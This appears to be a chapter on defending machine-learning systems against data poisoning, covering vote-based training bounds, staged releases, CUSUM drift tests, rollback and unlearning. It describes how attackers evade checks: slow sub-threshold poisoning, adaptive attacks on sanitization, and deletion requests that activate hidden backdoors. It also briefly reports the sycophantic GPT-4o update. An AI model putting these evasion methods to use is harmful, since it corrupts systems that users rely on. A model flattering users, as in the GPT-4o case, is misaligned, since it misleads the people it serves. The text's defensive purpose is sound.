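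### Learning only from majority votes

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit influence by letting each round of training learn almost nothing from the data. Their method, BBoxER, improves a finished language model as follows:

1. A search algorithm proposes a slightly modified model.
2. Users, or a set of test questions, compare it with the best model so far.
3. The algorithm learns only which of the two won, and uses this to propose the next model.

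After b rounds, the data have supplied only b yes-or-no answers. A false vote can influence only the choice between candidates that the search algorithm generated, so it cannot insert a sentence or a gradient into the model.

Suppose each round collects s votes and the attacker can change m of them. Labiad and colleagues give the limit

P(the attack changes the final model) ≤ b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

They assume that honest votes are independent and that a simple majority decides between two models. Voters who all react to the same news story would violate the independence assumption.

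For a given level of risk, the number of votes an attacker needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to √s/b. If a service has four times as many users, the attacker needs about twice as many votes, which is half the previous share. In this respect, a larger service is easier to attack if the attacker can obtain a fixed percentage of its accounts.

The formula's constant also appears to be too small by a factor of two. The formula relies on an upper limit for the chance that a vote between equally popular models ends in a particular result. With 100 voters, this limit is 4.0% for an exact tie, but the true chance is 8.0%. Doubling the bound corrects this and does not affect its growth with √s.

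The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Over 150 rounds of a million votes each, the published limit reaches 100% when the attacker controls eight votes per round, and the corrected limit does so at four. In the paper's school mathematics experiments, which used 7,473 training questions, even the published limit exceeds 100% for a single altered answer.

Real attacks would often be harder than these figures suggest, because the bound allows for a near tie in every round. If 51% of a million honest voters prefer one model, the attacker has to change 10,000 votes to overturn the result. When a few votes decide a round, almost half of the honest voters preferred the winner anyway. The bound also counts changes to the final model that do no harm.

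The main experiments test learning and the leakage of training data, not poisoning. They show that the method can improve a model, but slowly. After 1,200 rounds, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had gained about half as much accuracy on the mathematics questions as it did from ordinary fine-tuning with five passes through the data. Each round requires a full pass. The poisoning bound also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the guarantee is eight times weaker after 1,200 rounds than after 150.

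## Detecting poisoning, testing the defences and undoing the damage

Caps and certificates limit the damage an attack can do, but they don't help the operator detect one under way. To detect an attack and undo its damage, the operator has to check each new model before relying on it and be able to restore an earlier one.

### From new reports to a released model

A cautious update has five steps:

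1. Hold new reports back for a while before learning from them.
2. Train a candidate model on them, leaving the current model in service.
3. Compare the two models on trusted reference data and on a separate set of sensitive cases.
4. Release the candidate to a small share of users.
5. Release it to everyone, and keep the earlier versions.

Holding reports back gives the operator time to find fake accounts before their reports count. It works best if outsiders can't predict when the holding period ends. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, explains that Wikipedia is vulnerable because it publishes copies of its content at known times. Someone who edits pages just before a copy is made can get false text into it before other editors notice. An analysis cited in the guidance found that attackers could have poisoned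 as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A service that retrains at a fixed time, such as 2 a.m. every night, is vulnerable for the same reason.

A live traffic map can't wait a day to show a jam, so it can rely on caps for the live estimate. It can still hold reports back before learning long-term patterns from them, such as the usual speed on each street at each hour.

In the third step, average accuracy can hide a narrow attack. Suppose the company from the spam example tests its candidate filter on 10,000 trusted messages, three of which mention Henderson. Blocking all three lowers accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, too little to notice. The company could catch the attack by also requiring the candidate to let through every message in a separate set of bids and invoices, but only if that set includes mail from Henderson.

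Operators can't list every possible target in advance, but they can run both models on recent unlabelled mail and look for clusters among the decisions that differ. If the candidate changes 400 of 100,000 decisions, and 60 of those concern one supplier, someone should read a few of the messages.

The trial release can also miss faults that affect few users. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 has a 95% chance of reaching at least one person in a random trial of 3,000, but that person still has to recognise it. A trial with 1% of drivers may include nobody who uses Mill Street.

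The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through tests and a small user trial but was still sycophantic after release. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but the company believes that the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The tests in the third step therefore have to cover the exact model that users will get. The agencies' guidance also calls for new validation each time user feedback enters a model.

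### Rejecting reports that lower accuracy

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), introduced earlier for spam filters, applies the third step to single reports. To test a message, Nelson and colleagues trained one small filter on 20 other messages and a second on the same 20 plus the message, then compared the two filters on 50 more. They repeated this five times with different samples. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. The threshold for rejection can lie between those figures.

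An attacker who knows the threshold can shorten the word list until each message does no more harm than ordinary spam, then send more messages. A focused attack on Henderson's mail passes without a shortened list if none of the 50 test messages mentions the name.

Slow attacks can also pass because each night's damage is too small to trigger a rejection. Suppose the operator rejects a night's reports if they lower the filter's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, because smaller differences could be chance on a test set of a few thousand messages. An attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.15 points a night passes every time, and after 30 nights accuracy has fallen by 4.5 points. If the operator also compares each candidate model with a fixed older one and allows a total loss of one point, the attack fails on the seventh night, when the loss would reach 1.05 points.

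Comparing filters on a fixed test set requires trusted data, but those data become less relevant as spam changes. If the operator updates the test set with incoming mail without checking the messages, the attacker can poison the test set too.

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) points out that this kind of test assumes the operator has enough labelled data to set some aside and that the first version of the model was trained on clean data. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) adds that the method can overfit when the data set is small compared with the number of features. Training a copy of a large model for every report is not feasible, but grouping reports by source or subject and testing 200 groups may be. Grouping could also catch colluders whose individual reports have too little effect to measure.

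### An honest change or a patient attack?

Suppose the average speed reported from Mill Street falls by 3 km/h over a month. Roadworks could have caused this, or an attacker could have submitted reports with slightly lower speeds each day. The daily averages might be the same in both cases, so no test that uses only those averages can tell them apart.

The agencies' guidance gives the rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This may well be true in general, but it is a poor way to decide a particular case, because a boiling frog attack is gradual by design and an ordinary accident on Mill Street causes an abrupt change.

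Statistics can at least reveal a small, lasting change sooner. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up shortfalls from a normal value. For Mill Street, with a normal morning speed of 50 km/h, the daily calculation is

new sum = old sum + (50 − today's average speed) − k

with any negative result replaced by zero. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h, which JMP, a maker of statistical software, calls the decision interval. With k = 1 and h = 10, six days might look like this:

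| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 49 | 47 | 48 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

The alarm goes off on day 6. If the daily average normally has a standard deviation of 2 km/h, no day was more than two standard deviations below normal, so testing each day separately would probably have found nothing.

Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. SAS's documentation describes choosing h and k by the average time to an alarm, which should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The approximate figures below assume k = 1 and independent, normally distributed daily averages.

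| h (km/h) | Days between false alarms on one street | False alarms per day on 10,000 streets | Days to detect a 2 km/h drop | Days to detect a 1 km/h drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 | 30 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 930 | 11 | 10 | 38 |
| 16 | 19,000 | 0.5 | 16 | 84 |

A setting that seems to raise very few false alarms on one street produces 11 a day across a city. An operator with a small team would have to choose a setting like the one in the last row and accept that a modest attack could run for weeks.

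The test does limit how much an attacker can lower the average without raising an alarm. Over n days with no alarm, the shortfalls can add up to at most nk + h. With h = 10, that is 40 km/h over 30 days, or an average of 1.3 km/h a day. But the attacker can spread this total unevenly. On an otherwise steady street, they could lower the average by 11 km/h on one morning, wait ten days for the sum to return to zero, and do it again. A separate limit on each day's change would catch these larger drops.

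The limit also depends on the normal value staying fixed. If the operator re-estimates it every month to keep up with real changes, an attacker can lower the speed by another 0.5 km/h each month, for a total of 6 km/h after a year. With h = 10, the test would raise perhaps two or three alarms on Mill Street in that time, which the operator could easily miss among thousands of false ones from the rest of the city.

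### Evidence that separates the two

To tell whether roadworks or an attack caused an alarm, the operator needs evidence that would differ between the two. The most direct evidence comes from an independent sensor. If a camera on Mill Street still measures 50 km/h while the phones average 47, the phones are wrong, whatever the reason.

The operator can also check whether a drop in average speed comes from a few sources or from most of them. Roadworks slow nearly everyone, but an attacker with 10% of the reports who lowers the average from 50 to 47 km/h has to report about 20 km/h while the other phones still average 50. The operator can recalculate the average without one group of accounts at a time to see whether a single group accounts for the drop. It should choose the groups by registration date, device type or network rather than by reported speed, because removing the slowest 10% of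 phones always raises the average.

One way to detect poisoning is to compare reports from old and new accounts. If accounts more than a year old report no change while new ones report a traffic jam, the operator should suspect the new ones. Tourists unfamiliar with the road could produce a milder version of the same pattern, and an attacker with old accounts would pass the test.

Random audits are harder to prepare for. If 10% of a street's reports are false, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one false report. If 2% are false, the chance is 33%, and the operator needs to check about 100 reports to raise it to 87%. Audits spread over the whole city would mostly miss Mill Street, so an alarm should trigger extra audits there.

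Because ratings have no true value to audit against, the operator can check them by inviting a random sample of established users to rate the same items. Attackers cannot add themselves to this sample, although they can volunteer as many ratings as the system allows. A large gap between the invited and volunteered ratings deserves investigation, though it may arise only because people who volunteer ratings have different tastes.

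### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Filters for suspicious training data can catch known attacks and still miss new ones designed to evade them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) found that such filters caught every existing attack tested. It then presented three new attacks that evaded a broad range of filters, including those based on nearest neighbours, training loss and distance from the centre of a class.

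Researchers still publish defences tested only against attacks that weren't adapted to evade them. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that the false examples in beta poisoning lie close together and near the average of the class they imitate. They built four defences on this observation, and two of them achieved perfect scores on two sets of images. One of these two flags any example whose average distance to its neighbours falls below a threshold. An attacker who knew this could spread the false examples out, which might weaken the attack, but the scores against the original attack don't show by how much.

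In a fair test, the attacker has a full description of the defence, including its thresholds, and a copy to practise on. Only keys and random choices made during operation stay secret. The attacker controls the largest plausible share of the reports about the target, coordinates all of them, and can change tactics after each update. Once the defender has fixed the settings, the tester looks for the best attack against them.

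A test of a defence should run for as many updates as the real system would make before someone checked it closely. A defence that stops 99% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. The results should include average accuracy, how often the attacker achieves the specific goal, and how much the defence harms honest users when there is no attack, especially users with unusual data.

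Several of the studies described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, applied parts of this test, and published or standard defences did badly. Examples are the attack by Gregoriadis and colleagues on their own RankGuard, the vote rigging by Min and colleagues, and the film promotion by Yan and colleagues. Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned robot records evaded a CUSUM among other checks, describe the defences they tested as non-adaptive, meaning nobody had adjusted them to the attack. Any better defence would need to be tested the same way, which can lead to improvements, as the repair to RankGuard showed.

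### Returning to an earlier version

The quickest repair is to restore an earlier model. OpenAI finished releasing the faulty GPT-4o update on a Friday, monitored the results, and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

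OpenAI knew which update was at fault, but after a slow attack the operator first has to find a clean version. An operator who keeps only seven nightly copies and discovers the attack 30 days after it began has no clean version left. Keeping seven daily, twelve weekly and twelve monthly copies covers more than a year with 31 models. If the false behaviour grew steadily, the operator can find the copy where it first appears in about five tests, by halving the range each time. Restoring a copy from well before that point is safer, because a model can be partly poisoned before its behaviour visibly changes.

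Restoring an earlier version of the model also discards what it has since learned from honest feedback, so a spam filter from three months ago will miss the new kinds of spam that have appeared since. A running mean may not need to be restored, because once the false reports stop, honest ones halve the error about every 69 reports when η = 0.01.

### Retraining without the suspect sources

Retraining from a clean starting point without the false reports keeps what the system learned from honest ones, but it removes the poison completely only if the operator has found every false report. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that a victim of poisoning may have identified only some of the false data, unlike someone deleting data for privacy reasons, who knows exactly what to delete. If so, retraining on the remaining data teaches the new model the same false behaviour.

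Removing most of the poisoned data may achieve very little if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. If an attacker had planted 1,000 poisoned documents in those experiments and the operator had found and removed 75% of them, the remaining 250 would still have been enough to create a backdoor.

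An operator should therefore remove every report from a suspect source and from sources closely linked to it, not only the reports that look false. This also discards some honest data. The earlier model can stay in service during retraining, so the operator usually has time to investigate which accounts are linked.

### Approximate unlearning

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

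One of their attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The table shows the accuracy after several repairs.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, a specialised unlearning method | 85.5% | 84.2% |
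| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps for the poison | 10% | 10% |

The last three methods left the model less accurate than the poisoned one, and the method in the final row left it no better than guessing. Further training on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy but typically failed against targeted attacks, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have thought this repair had nearly succeeded.

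No method matched retraining across all the attacks and models, and success on one task did not carry over to another. For example, reversing the training steps helped against targeted poisoning in an image classifier but not in GPT-2, a small language model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more computation. They may also move it in directions that clean data hardly affect, so further training on clean data does not reverse the shift, just as the server's own data never corrected the second parameter in the FLTrust example. Pawelczyk and colleagues' evidence for both reasons comes from simple linear models, so it is only suggestive for large networks.

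They also devised a more sensitive test for leftover influence. The tester adds faint random noise to some training examples and keeps a copy of it. After unlearning, the tester checks whether the model's response to small changes in those examples still correlates with the noise. If the unlearning was perfect, it should not. The unlearning methods mostly passed a standard test, which uses the model's errors to infer whether an example was in the training data, but none fully passed the noise test. An operator could plant harmless marked examples to find out before an emergency whether its unlearning method works.

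Later work has not overturned the finding. In *MUBox* (2025), the operator again knew which data were poisoned, and success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method maintained accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the performance of existing methods fell quickly when the operator had identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's method is meant for cases where the operator has identified only some of these data. Unlearning with it reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

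*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that poisoning is an especially informative test of unlearning because the operator can check whether the harmful behaviour has gone. But a method that passes one poisoning test may fail another. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) warns that a backdoor's trigger usually has nothing in common with the remaining data, so removing it is weak evidence that a method can remove data that overlap with the rest, as false speeds and ratings often do. For now, unlearning is at best a stopgap while the operator retrains the system.

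### Deletion requests as an attack

Attackers can also exploit unlearning. In *Hidden Poison*, Di and colleagues describe an attacker who submits false data that have almost no effect at first, then asks the operator to delete part of them. That part was masking the rest, so deleting it activates the poison. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a similar attack that uses a request to forget clean data. The attacker hides a trigger by spreading it over conflicting examples, and removing some of them strengthens the backdoor. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that poisoned data can also slow down certain unlearning methods, so that each deletion takes more computation.

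A model updated by a deletion should therefore go through the same tests before release as after any other update. When an account asks to delete some of its reports, the operator can stop using any of that account's reports for the shared model. This defeats the masking trick unless the attacker split its two parts between accounts.

### Honest reports from a poisoned period

Deleting every false report may still leave damage, because the poisoned model influenced honest reports. In the bookshop example, suppose six of the craft book's 40 real buyers also bought the obscure book because the shop recommended it. After the shop deletes the ten fake accounts, the link is still 15%, compared with the 20% the fakes alone had created.

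Missing data are harder to spot. A bandit algorithm that wrongly abandoned a headline has few clicks on it from that period, and a spam filter that blocked Henderson's mail received almost no corrections. Ratings of a chatbot are similarly biased because people could rate only the answers the poisoned model gave. An operator can leave out all data from the period, or keep only data that the model did not influence, such as clicks on randomly displayed items and purchases from searches.

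The system also learns reputations, acceptance regions and the "normal" speed in a CUSUM test. These may all have adapted to the attack, so the operator has to restore them to the same date as the model.

All of this requires records from before the attack. For each report, the operator needs the source, the time, the original value, the weight it received and the updates that used it. The operator also needs the model version the user saw and the probability with which the system chose to show an item. Each saved model must be kept with its settings, a list of its training data and the state of the filters around it. Storage is rarely the obstacle, since ten million reports a day at 200 bytes each take up 2 gigabytes.

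The agencies' guidance recommends a signed, append-only record of changes to the data, with each revision signed by the person who made it. This prevents an intruder from altering past entries unnoticed, but a false speed submitted through the normal app will be recorded with a valid signature.

The main drawback of keeping reports for retraining is the risk to privacy. Months of location reports linked to accounts are a target for thieves, and some users will have a right to have them deleted. Replacing account names with random codes, storing the key separately and deleting the reports after a set period reduce the risk, but retraining can then no longer undo an attack that lasts longer than that period. With secure aggregation in federated learning, the server never sees individual model changes, so it cannot remove the suspect devices' past contributions and retrain on the rest. It can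 only return to a version from before those devices joined, or start the training again with the remaining devices.
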